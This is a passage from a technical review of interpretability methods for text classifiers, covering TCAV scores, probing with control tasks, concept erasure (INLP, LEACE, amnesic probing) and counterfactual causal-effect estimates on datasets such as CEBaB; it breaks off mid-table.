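The sensitivity scores match the classifiers' failures. Moving towards explicit abuse almost always raised the Wiki classifier's logit, but moving towards the implicit abuse in EA never did. The EA classifier, trained on many implicit examples, was sensitive to both kinds and reached an AUC of 0.94 on EA's test tweets. A classifier trained on CH, where the abuse is mostly explicit, showed no significant sensitivity to EA's implicit abuse. An analyst with 100 examples could therefore have predicted the Wiki classifier's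 weakness without a large labelled test set.

The Wiki classifier's score of 0.32 for implicit abuse from CH has a standard deviation of 0.44. For scores between 0 and 1 with this mean, the largest possible standard deviation is √(0.32 × 0.68), or 0.47, which would require every score to be exactly 0 or 1. Most of the 1,000 vectors must therefore have raised the logit for nearly all the tweets or for almost none, much as they would with a linear output layer. So 0.32 is closer to the share of five-tweet samples whose average happened to point towards "abusive", and does not mean that the feature mattered for a third of the tweets. This fits the researchers' observation that the choice of input texts made little difference.

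### What a score of zero means

A score of 0.00 means only that the logit never rises. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that a feature with no effect and a feature that always lowers the logit can both score zero. If the vectors for random tweets had raised and lowered the logit at random, their scores would have averaged around 0.5. Their scores of zero suggest instead that moving towards an average tweet consistently lowers the logit for abuse, which is plausible because most tweets are not abusive.

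This matters for the other features because the vectors in the 2022 study are plain averages, which contain whatever all tweets have in common as well as the feature itself. Suppose the average ordinary tweet has the representation (1, 3) and the feature adds (0.6, 0.8), so the average of the feature's examples is (1.6, 3.8). With the gradient (2, −1), the feature alone gives S = 0.4, but the average of its examples gives S = 3.2 − 3.8 = −0.6. The TCAV score is then zero even though the feature raises the logit. The Wiki classifier may therefore respond weakly to implicit abuse despite its score of 0.00. The contrast with explicit abuse is still informative, because the vectors for explicit abuse contain the same common part and scored 0.96.

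### Choosing examples for retraining

Nejadgholi and colleagues also used the vectors to choose new tweets for training the Wiki classifier. It already recognised explicit abuse, so more explicit examples would probably improve it little. They therefore defined a "degree of explicitness" for single texts. They average the representation of a new text with those of two explicitly abusive examples, compute the TCAV score of the resulting vector, and repeat this with many pairs of examples. The mean score stays near 1 if the new text is also explicitly abusive and falls if it is not, because the text then pulls the vector away from explicit abuse.

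The measure separated implicit from explicit abuse better than the classifier's confidence did. But a harmless text could also shift the vector away, so a low degree of explicitness doesn't identify implicit abuse by itself. This was not a problem in the retraining experiment, because the candidate tweets came from EA's training set and already had labels. The researchers added the tweets with the lowest degree of explicitness to the Wikipedia comments and retrained the classifier. For comparison, they did the same with the tweets on which the classifier was least confident, a common way to choose training examples.

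| Tweets added to the training data | AUC on EA | F1 on EA | F1 on Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 3,000 with the lowest degree of explicitness | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 4,000 with the lowest confidence | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| All 16,000 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The 3,000 selected tweets helped more than the full set of 16,000 and did not lower F1 on the original Wikipedia comments. The researchers chose the best number of tweets for each method using EA's test set, so the EA figures are somewhat optimistic. The improvement was smaller on CH, which they did not use for this choice. AUC there rose from 0.74 to 0.78 with the degree of explicitness and to 0.75 with confidence. Retraining gives the explanation practical support that TCAV scores alone can't, since a misleading measure would be unlikely to pick out such useful examples.

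### Sentiment and identity terms

Collecting 100 suitable tweets takes work, and they may share properties besides the intended one. Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) avoided this in *Towards Procedural Fairness* by generating their examples. They completed the sentence "They are …" with 100 adjectives for each of five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. The classifier was a public RoBERTa model trained on more than 1.8 million online comments. Its developers had already tried to reduce its bias against comments that mention identity groups.

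For the label "toxicity", very negative sentiment had a TCAV score of 0.87 and negative sentiment 0.47. For "insult", the scores were 0.92 and 0.77. Neutral and positive sentiment scored zero for every label, so the sentence pattern itself did not cause the higher scores. Sentiment had no effect on "obscene", but sentences with profanity scored 0.75 for that label.

The researchers then checked these results without using any vectors, by appending the sentences to random tweets. Very negative sentences raised the probability of toxicity by 0.22 on average and negative ones by 0.12, while the rest changed it by 0.01 at most. A mixture of very negative and very positive sentences raised the probability by 0.11, almost as much as the negative sentences, but its TCAV score was only 0.01. The very positive sentences had almost no effect on the probability, so the mixture's average increase was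 about half that of the very negative sentences. Its TCAV score was low because the opposite sentiments largely cancel when the representations are averaged. Nejadgholi and colleagues regard this as an advantage of TCAV, because it responds only to a coherent feature. For the same reason, a low score may come from a badly assembled set of examples.

When the sentences named a group, the results depended on which group it was. For "women", the scores for toxicity and insult still followed the sentiment as expected. For "gay people", "Black people" and "Muslims", they stayed high even when the adjectives were very positive. For "disabled people", even very negative adjectives had no effect. Because every sentence about a group contains its name, the averaged vector represents the name as well as the sentiment. The high scores therefore suggest that the name outweighs the adjective, not that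 the classifier treats praise as toxic. Subtracting the average vector for neutral sentences about the same group would have isolated the sentiment.

### When a classifier relies on a feature too much

A TCAV score depends only on the signs of the directional derivatives, so a slight effect on every text scores as high as a large one. Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, added a measure of size, the TCAV magnitude:

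TCAV magnitude = sum of all positive S(x) / number of texts

The two texts with derivatives of 0.4 and −0.2 have a magnitude of 0.4/2 = 0.2. The researchers wanted to detect classifiers that treat a relevant feature as if it were enough on its own to decide the label. Negative emotion is common in abusive texts, but also in texts where people describe being abused. A classifier that labels every text with negative emotion as abusive has learned what they call a false sufficiency.

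They first measured false sufficiency directly with HateCheck, a collection of test sentences for hate-speech detectors. They took 140 hateful sentences that describe a group in very negative terms and 140 harmless ones that object to such descriptions, such as "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting." For each classifier, they plotted accuracy at every decision threshold and subtracted the area under the curve from 1 to get the false sufficiency. A classifier that cannot tell the two kinds of sentence apart has an accuracy of 0.5 at every threshold, so its false sufficiency is 0.5.

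The three classifiers were RoBERTa models named after their training data: Civil Comments, Jigsaw and TweetEval. For the TCAV measures, the researchers returned to separating hyperplanes, each trained on 50 sentences of the form "[group] are [emotion word]" and 200 random tweets. The values in brackets are for vectors made from random tweets.

| Classifier | False sufficiency | TCAV score | TCAV magnitude |
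|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.41 | 0.67 (0.5) | 0.05 (0.00) |
| Jigsaw | 0.40 | 1.00 (0.7) | 0.04 (0.05) |
| TweetEval | 0.50 | 1.00 (0.7) | 0.15 (0.01) |

TweetEval stands out on both the HateCheck test and the magnitude. Its false sufficiency matches that of a classifier that ignores the difference between insulting a group and defending it, and the other two classifiers do only slightly better. The ordinary TCAV score can't separate TweetEval from Jigsaw, since both reach 1.00. Such scores can mislead when read on their own, because random vectors, which have no meaning, score 0.7 on average for two of the classifiers.

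The agreement is weaker in a second experiment, which uses separate emotions and groups such as teachers and football players. Each cell gives the false sufficiency first and the TCAV magnitude second.

| Emotion | Civil Comments | Jigsaw | TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.13 / 0.05 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.36 / 0.20 |
| Anger | 0.35 / 0.02 | 0.28 / 0.05 | 0.36 / 0.17 |
| Sadness | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.11 |
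| Fear | 0.25 / 0.01 | 0.22 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.13 |

TweetEval again has the highest value on both measures. For all four emotions, Civil Comments has higher false sufficiency than Jigsaw but lower magnitude. For anger, Civil Comments is almost as bad as TweetEval in the direct test, yet its magnitude is less than an eighth as large. Within Jigsaw, disgust has the largest magnitude and the smallest false sufficiency. The two approaches agree only on which classifier is worst, so these results only partly support Nejadgholi and colleagues' conclusion that the approaches agree.

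One reason to be cautious about the TCAV magnitude is that it depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling all of a classifier's logits would double the magnitude without changing the predicted label. The researchers advise against using the magnitude as an absolute score and recommend it for comparing classifiers, but differences in scale can distort those comparisons too.

### Would another sample give the same result?

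In their 2022 study of implicit abuse, Nejadgholi and colleagues first trained linear separators, but the results depended so much on the choice of random tweets that the team could not reproduce them. They used averages instead. Later work partly explains this instability and shows that it affects more than one kind of vector.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of such a vector shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random reference examples. They confirmed this on images, tables and text. For text, they tested a BERT classifier of film reviews and SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, using sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives as the features. The directional derivatives became more stable at the same rate.

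The TCAV scores often did not stabilize as reference examples were added. For one layer of the BERT classifier, with vectors from logistic regression, the variance of the score followed the curve 0.329/N + 0.0226, where N is the number of reference examples. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.24 with 10 examples and about 0.15 with 300, and adding more would barely reduce it. Two runs on the same feature, layer and classifier could easily give scores of 0.7 and 0.55.

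The cause is the hard cut-off at zero. If a feature has almost no effect on a text, its derivative may be 0.001 with one sample of reference examples and −0.001 with another. This negligible difference changes the text's contribution to the score from 1 to 0. Many texts can flip together because they share the same vector. The scores are therefore least reliable for features with little or no effect, which are often the ones an analyst is unsure about.

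Researchers disagree about the remedy. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the reference examples into several batches, computing a score from each and averaging them. For a stable vector, as opposed to a stable score, they recommend the difference of averages with as many examples as possible. Schnoor and colleagues (2026) prefer to use all the examples for one vector and to soften the cut-off. They divide each derivative by τ, its standard deviation across samples of examples, and convert the result with Φ, the cumulative normal distribution:

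contribution of a text = Φ(S(x)/τ)

A derivative of 0.4 contributes 0.98 if τ is 0.2, but only 0.69 if τ is 0.8. A derivative of zero contributes 0.5, so a feature with no effect no longer looks like one that lowers the logit. Under the method's assumptions, each contribution is the probability that the feature raises the logit for that text. In theory, a softened score can have the same mean as the batch method with no more variance. The softened score was tested on photographs of birds, so its benefit for text classifiers has yet to be shown.

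A stable vector may still not represent the intended feature. If all the abusive examples are tweets about China and the non-abusive reference examples are about any topic, even a stable vector will mix abuse with the topic of China. Non-abusive tweets about China would be better reference examples. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of mixing in image models. In a skin lesion classifier, the choice of reference examples substantially changed what a vector meant, and mixed features made some explanations impossible to interpret. Schnoor and colleagues (2025) warn that a vector can depend heavily on the rather arbitrary choice of reference examples. They altered a vector for an image classifier to push its TCAV scores up or down, which showed how much room this dependence leaves for manipulation.

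Before using a vector to represent a feature, analysts can check whether the examples used to compute it agree with each other. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examined vectors computed from contrasting pairs of texts. Adding such a vector to a model's representations to change its behaviour is called steering. Steering worked more reliably when the differences between the paired representations were closer in direction to the overall vector. However, agreement can't rule out a confounding property shared by the pairs. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that a vector may pick up other factors that occur together with the feature in the examples.

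### Is a feature a straight direction?

All these methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a feature corresponds to one direction that is the same everywhere in the representation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature that a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which only some are. The strong version is false. For example, language models represent the days of the week as a circle, so the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday.

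The evidence is more encouraging for some features that matter to text classifiers. The survey lists studies that found directions for the sentiment of film reviews, toxicity and political perspective. But success with one feature is weak evidence of success with another, and the result can depend on how the feature is defined. Researchers trained probes on a small language model that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. The probes reached only 62–75% accuracy at distinguishing black pieces from white ones, but 99% at distinguishing the current player's pieces from the opponent's. A failed probe for "exaggeration" might likewise mean that the classifier represents a slightly different property.

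A single direction could fail completely to identify sarcasm. Suppose a layer represents the literal sentiment of a remark and the pleasantness of the situation as two numbers, each 1 or −1. Sarcastic remarks, in which the two conflict, lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), while sincere remarks lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If all four cases are equally common, both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of averages is zero, and no straight line separates the groups. A linear probe would therefore miss sarcasm, even though the layer contains everything needed to recognise it. If most sarcasm is false praise, a direction would catch that form but miss sarcastic complaints about something good. A later layer might also compute the conflict itself and represent it as a direction.

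The choice of layer therefore matters. Lee and colleagues report that sentiment directions tend to work best in the middle of a network, whereas the main mathematical arguments for linearity apply only to the last layer. Nicolson and colleagues found in image models that vectors for the same feature from different layers can affect the output differently, and they recommend testing several layers. Even when a linear probe can detect a feature, other methods may not produce a good vector for it. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, concept vectors from an algorithm called RFM did worse than the probes on all three topics, and on environmental and social topics they were also less accurate than a classifier based on ordinary text embeddings.

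For these reasons, Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a linear feature is well defined only if it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset. One study they review defines gender by word pairs such as "king" and "queen", and another defines it by sentences that invite assumptions about a nurse's gender. Both studies call the result a gender feature, but a classifier could respond to one but not the other.

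## Does the classifier use a feature that its representations contain?

A probe can detect a feature that the classifier's later layers may not use. Most text classifiers start from a language model trained to predict words in all kinds of text, so they inherit much information that their task doesn't need. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, calls this information "leftover".

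### A classifier that ignores sarcasm

Consider a film-review classifier built on BERT. Pretraining gives BERT a reason to represent sarcasm, because sarcastic and sincere remarks tend to appear among different words. Its developers then train it to label reviews as positive or negative, using data with hardly any sarcasm. In a simplified last layer, the first number is the amount of praise and the second is 1 for sarcastic reviews and 0 for sincere ones. After training, the classifier computes:

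logit for "positive" = 2 × praise + 0 × sarcasm

"Brilliant, I slept right through it" has the representation (1, 1), and "Brilliant, I watched it twice" has (1, 0). A probe can tell them apart from the second number. The classifier gives both a logit of 2 and labels both positive. It gets the first review wrong even though its representation contains the information needed to correct the mistake.

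The directional derivative is correctly zero here, because it is the dot product of the gradient (2, 0) and the sarcasm direction (0, 1). But an analyst has to estimate that direction from examples. If the sarcastic examples contain more praise than the sincere ones, the difference between their average representations might be (0.5, 1). The derivative is then 1, and the classifier appears to use sarcasm when it doesn't.

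### How much a probe can learn by itself

A probe is also a trained classifier, so its accuracy partly reflects what it has learned for itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

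| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large network could have reached much of its accuracy by memorising words. The control also affects comparisons between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that individual words are easier to recognise there.

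*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. Its prompt-based probe looked the least selective of those compared on control tasks, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite.

### Information that the task does not need

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this by training a model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using data in which tense could not help. They kept only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, which left about 70,000 for training. They trained a second model on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs and probed both models for tense. The verbs in the probe's test data did not appear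 in its training data, so memorising words could not explain the probe's success.

For one type of network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% on the past-tense model and 82.9% on the ordinary one, compared with 50% for guessing. The results were similarly close for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural. Probe accuracy therefore can't distinguish a model that might use tense from one that didn't need to.

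Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues trained from random word vectors instead, tense accuracy fell to about 63% for both models. In another experiment, which used strings of letters, they inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. The letter was irrelevant to the task, but probes still detected it well above chance, though less accurately when the network's representations were smaller.

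Word vectors still complicate probing in newer models. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could recover information about a word's letters from its own tokens in every model tested, largely because the initial token vectors already contain it. The paper recommends measuring how much a probe can recover from those initial vectors before crediting a model with knowledge that it doesn't express. Similarly, an analyst who finds information about exaggeration in a clickbait classifier's representations could run the same probe on the pretrained model to check whether training it to detect clickbait added any of that information.

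### Erasing a feature

A more direct test is to remove the feature from the representations and see whether the output changes. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) for this kind of concept erasure. For a feature with two values, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the feature. Its weights form a vector u.
2. Remove the part of every representation r that lies along u: r′ = r − ((r·u)/(u·u))u. Now r′·u = 0 for every text, so this probe gives all texts the same score.
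3. Train a new probe on the edited representations. If it still does better than always guessing the most common value, repeat the removal with the new probe's weights.

The vectors with r·u = 0 make up the probe's nullspace, which gives the method its name. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds to remove gender from word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%.

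Each round can also damage other information. In the earlier example, a headline's first number is exaggeration plus celebrity news and its second is celebrity news alone, so a good probe has the weights u = (1, −1). Two headlines each have 2 units of celebrity news. One also has 1 unit of exaggeration, as half of all headlines do, and the other has none.

| | Exaggerates | Does not exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
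| Original | (3, 2) | (2, 2) |
| INLP, round 1 | (2.5, 2.5) | (2, 2) |
| INLP, round 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| LEACE | (2.5, 2) | (2.5, 2) |

The first round leaves a difference between the headlines and mixes exaggeration into the second number. The second round removes the rest, including all the celebrity news. If the classifier uses only the second number as its logit, it does not use exaggeration, but the first round still changes the first headline's logit from 2 to 2.5.

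The table's last row comes from *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a method of the same name, short for least-squares concept erasure. It rests on a theorem: no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, as measured by standard training losses, exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of the feature. The reason is that a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average. Erasure therefore only has to make the averages equal. For a feature with two values, the formula reduces to:

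r′ = r − a(r)δ, where a(r) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(r − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Here δ is the difference between the two groups' averages and μ is the average of all texts. The matrix Σ records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The score a(r) estimates how much of the feature a text contains, and LEACE subtracts that amount along δ. In the example, a(r) is the exaggeration minus its average of 0.5, and δ is (1, 0). Both headlines become (2.5, 2), which preserves the information about celebrity news. Among all linear edits that equalise the averages, LEACE changes the representations least in mean squared distance.

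### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to find out which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They erased six properties, one at a time, from its last layer. In the main experiment BERT was given the complete sentence, so it mostly had to reproduce each word, and it was right 94% of the time. Because any large edit can do damage, they also removed, as a control, as many random directions from the 768-number representations as INLP had.

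| Erased property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (such as subject) | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (such as person) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
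| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of a feature that the representations contain but the model does not use. Probes detected them with over 80% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the more common value, but erasing them did not make the model's predictions worse. The model did use parts of speech. In a version of the experiment that hid the word to be predicted, erasing part-of-speech information changed predictions such as "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final".

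Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the effect of erasure (0.085, p = 0.871). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, since a test on six points can detect only a very strong relationship. The effects are also hard to compare because INLP removed 738 directions for one property and 22 for another. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance for this reason.

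A finding of no effect also holds only for the layer and task tested. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, erasing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.3%. Phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle layers, so BERT may have finished using them before the last layer.

### Smaller edits, smaller effects

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. Each cell gives the word accuracy after erasing the property, followed by the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

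| Erased property | INLP / random | LEACE / random |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6% / 4.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0% / 90.2% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With INLP, random removal lowered performance more than erasure did for two of the three properties, so those two results don't show whether BERT uses the properties. LEACE supports the original conclusion that BERT uses all three, but with much smaller effects: erasing grammatical relations lowers performance by about 7 points, rather than the 85 found with INLP. The results come from single runs, and the phrase-boundary data were not available for a repeat.

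The choice of method matters in larger models too. *LEACE* reports erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. In the smallest model, erasure with LEACE raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. An older method, SAL, raised it to 3.24, while random removal had no visible effect. An experiment that used only SAL would have made parts of speech look far more important than they did with LEACE.

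Accuracy can also miss a feature's effect. In another experiment from the same paper, a classifier predicted people's professions from short biographies. Erasing gender from its BERT representations lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%, but it reduced the typical gap between how often the classifier recognised women and men in the same profession from 0.198 to 0.084. Gender information, or something correlated with it, had affected which people the classifier got wrong more than its overall accuracy.

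### Correlated features

Erasing a feature can also remove others that tend to occur with it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even under ideal conditions, when separate numbers represent the feature and the information needed for the task, and the feature's numbers alone are enough for a perfect probe. Probes trained to leave the widest possible margin between two groups depend most on the examples nearest the boundary. If the task information also separates those examples, the probe gives it some weight because this widens the margin. INLP then damages that information. In experiments on four datasets, INLP removed more task information when the feature and task were more strongly correlated, until some classifiers were only guessing. Classifiers that had not used the feature became less accurate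 or began to use it.

LEACE has the same problem. In the review example, where the sarcastic and sincere groups differ by δ = (0.5, 1), LEACE has to equalise their average praise as well as their sarcasm. If the groups are equally large, this lowers the average logit of the sarcastic reviews by 0.5 and raises that of the sincere ones by 0.5. The classifier therefore appears to use sarcasm, although its weight on sarcasm is zero. Removing a random direction for comparison wouldn't expose the error, because removing one direction out of 768 usually makes little difference.

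In their second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct value of the erased property and retrained its final step. Accuracy mostly recovered, which shows that the property's value was enough to make up for most of the loss. They acknowledge that the edit may still have removed unrelated information. A better remedy for the review classifier would be to choose sarcastic and sincere examples with equal amounts of praise, but this works only for correlations the analyst knows about.

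Correlations can also hide information that remains in the representations. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that a probe may fail to predict gender across a whole dataset but still predict it among nurses alone, so in some experiments they trained each probe on people from a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE's guarantee covers only the dataset as a whole, and adds a separate requirement for each group.

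### Nonlinear traces and unnatural representations

Both methods remove only what a linear probe can detect. After the 35 rounds of INLP, a small neural network could still recover gender from the word vectors with 85.0% accuracy. This could be a severe problem for sarcasm, because sarcastic and sincere remarks can have the same average representation, as in the earlier example. In that case, LEACE would change nothing, even if the classifier relied entirely on a conflict that later layers computed.

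Elazar and colleagues also found that erased information can be recovered in BERT. After they erased parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. This is why the LLaMA experiment erased the information again at every layer. *LEACE* conjectures that removing every nonlinear trace without damaging the representation is generally infeasible. Nonlinear traces left in the last layer before a linear output don't matter, because the output can use only linear information. If erasing a feature there has no effect, that is better evidence that the classifier doesn't use it than the same result in a middle layer.

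Erasure may also create representations unlike those of any real text. Canby, Davies and colleagues point out in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) that no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. The alternative is to set the feature to its opposite value. AlterRep, a method from *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), does this by pushing a representation across the boundaries of INLP's probes.

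Canby and colleagues compared the two approaches on BERT's choice between "locks" and "lock" in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door". They trained separate probes to score completeness (how fully an edit changed the subject's number) and selectivity (how well it preserved the number of a nearby noun such as "keys") from 0 to 1. In the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, while AlterRep scored 1.00 and 0.72. At most settings, AlterRep made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time, which is strong evidence that BERT uses the subject's number. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to erasure, because the probes never saw erased representations in training. No method was reliable in every layer.

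### Evidence from current language models

Newer studies find that large language models can also contain information without using it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which a model chose the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. In one setting, a probe on the last layer identified the correct answer in 73.9% of these cases. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that in most layers, probes could recover with over 80% accuracy how often a letter occurs in a word, but they did worse at the position where the model predicts its answer. Some information may therefore fail to affect the output because it never fully reaches that position.

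Other work compares what probes detect with what changes the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a truthfulness probe for the language model Gemma 2 into small components. The components that mattered most to the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that most influenced the model. Removing the shared components changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of components changed 6% of outputs when they mattered only to the probe, and 1% when they were chosen at random.

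*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions that can strongly affect later layers. The probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and steering with their vectors worked much better. A slightly less accurate probe may therefore better show which features the model uses.

The results are harder to interpret when erasure and steering disagree. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied a kind of error in medical question answering that probes could detect. Erasing the relevant direction with LEACE lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, but steering along it did not correct the errors, and the probe's confidence in a case was uncorrelated with the effect of steering (r = −0.002). The paper concludes from the erasure result that the direction is more than a correlate of the errors. By Kumar and colleagues' argument,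 however, LEACE may have removed correlated information that the model needs. The paper itself estimates that 88% of the direction's signal is shared with ordinary task processing. It proposes using the probe to decide when the system should decline to answer. The developers of the review classifier could likewise use a sarcasm probe to send doubtful reviews to a person, even though the classifier does not use sarcasm.

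## How closely do the explanations match a feature's measured effect?

Erasing a feature can leave representations unlike those of any real text. Researchers can avoid this problem by editing the text itself, then comparing the change in the classifier's output with the effect given in the explanation.

### The effect of one edit

Suppose a classifier gives "Doctors are stunned by this one kitchen habit" a clickbait probability of 0.82. An editor supplies the missing fact and leaves the other words alone: "Doctors are stunned by this one kitchen habit: rinsing raw chicken". For this counterfactual text, the probability falls to 0.31. If f(x) is the classifier's output for a text x, the causal concept effect of this change on this one headline is:

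f(edited text) − f(original text) = 0.31 − 0.82 = −0.51

A global explanation needs the effect for a whole population of texts:

E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

Here E is the average over the texts X that the classifier might receive, and C is the feature, which changes from the value c to the value c′. "Do" means setting the feature to that value in every text, instead of selecting texts that already have it. Researchers estimate this population effect by averaging over many edited pairs. If supplying the missing fact changes the probability by −0.51, −0.20 and +0.02 for three headlines, the estimate is −0.23.

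Now suppose that replacing "stunned" with "concerned" lowers the probability of the original headline from 0.82 to 0.70, an effect of −0.12. Two rival explanations estimate both effects:

| Change to the headline | Measured effect | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the missing fact | −0.51 | −0.15 | −0.33 |
| Remove the exaggeration | −0.12 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Average error | | 0.23 | 0.20 |

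Explanation B is closer on average, but it ranks exaggeration slightly above the missing fact. Explanation A understates both effects but ranks them correctly, so it would be more useful to an editor who has time for only one change. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) calls a method order-faithful if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger true effect. They consider order-faithfulness a necessary condition for faithfulness, and the criterion suits methods whose scores have no natural scale.

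### Features that travel together

Comparing texts that already have a feature with texts that don't, instead of editing texts, can mismeasure the feature's effect. Suppose a classifier ignores sarcasm and gives every negative film review a 0.1 probability of being "positive" and every positive review 0.8. If 80% of sarcastic reviews are negative, compared with 30% of sincere ones, the sarcastic reviews average 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the sincere ones average 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.59. The gap is −0.35, even though sarcasm has no effect on the output. The reviewer's low opinion of the film is a confounder, because it makes sarcasm more likely and also affects the output through the rest of the review, so a fair comparison has to hold that opinion fixed.

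Sarcasm can also affect the output through another feature. Changing "I slept right through it" to "Brilliant, I slept right through it" adds a word of praise, which the classifier may treat as sincere. Praise is then a mediator, a feature on the path from sarcasm to the output. The total effect of sarcasm includes the effect of the added praise. To measure the direct effect, which excludes it, an editor has to keep the amount of praise constant.

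The same choice arises with the kitchen headline. A writer who names the habit has little need for "this one" and might write "Doctors are stunned by people who rinse raw chicken". If that version gets a probability of 0.12, the total effect of supplying the fact is −0.70, while the edit that kept "this one" gave a direct effect of −0.51. Both numbers are correct, but an explanation can match only one of them, so researchers have to decide which features influence which others before they measure anything. They record these assumptions in a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects.

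### From edited representations to edited reviews

*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020), an early work on these effects, uses the example of a news commentary about Donald Trump that is full of adjectives. A sentiment classifier might react to the politician or to the adjectives, and a correlation can't show which. At the time, no program could reliably change the politician in such an article and leave everything else the same. Feder and colleagues therefore trained another copy of BERT to forget one feature, such as adjectives, topic, gender or race, while retaining correlated features they wanted to hold fixed. They estimated the feature's effect as the difference between the classifier's results with the two versions of BERT. The drawback is that the second copy is a different model from the one that needs explaining.

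For *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable so that the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise became positive, negative or absent. In a simplified example, "rude waiter" becomes "friendly waiter". The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text and gave it one to five stars, and the majority label matched the goal of the edit in 99% of cases.

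The collection can show how people and a classifier each respond to the same change. The table gives the average increase in star rating when one feature changes from negative to positive.

| Feature | Human raters | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
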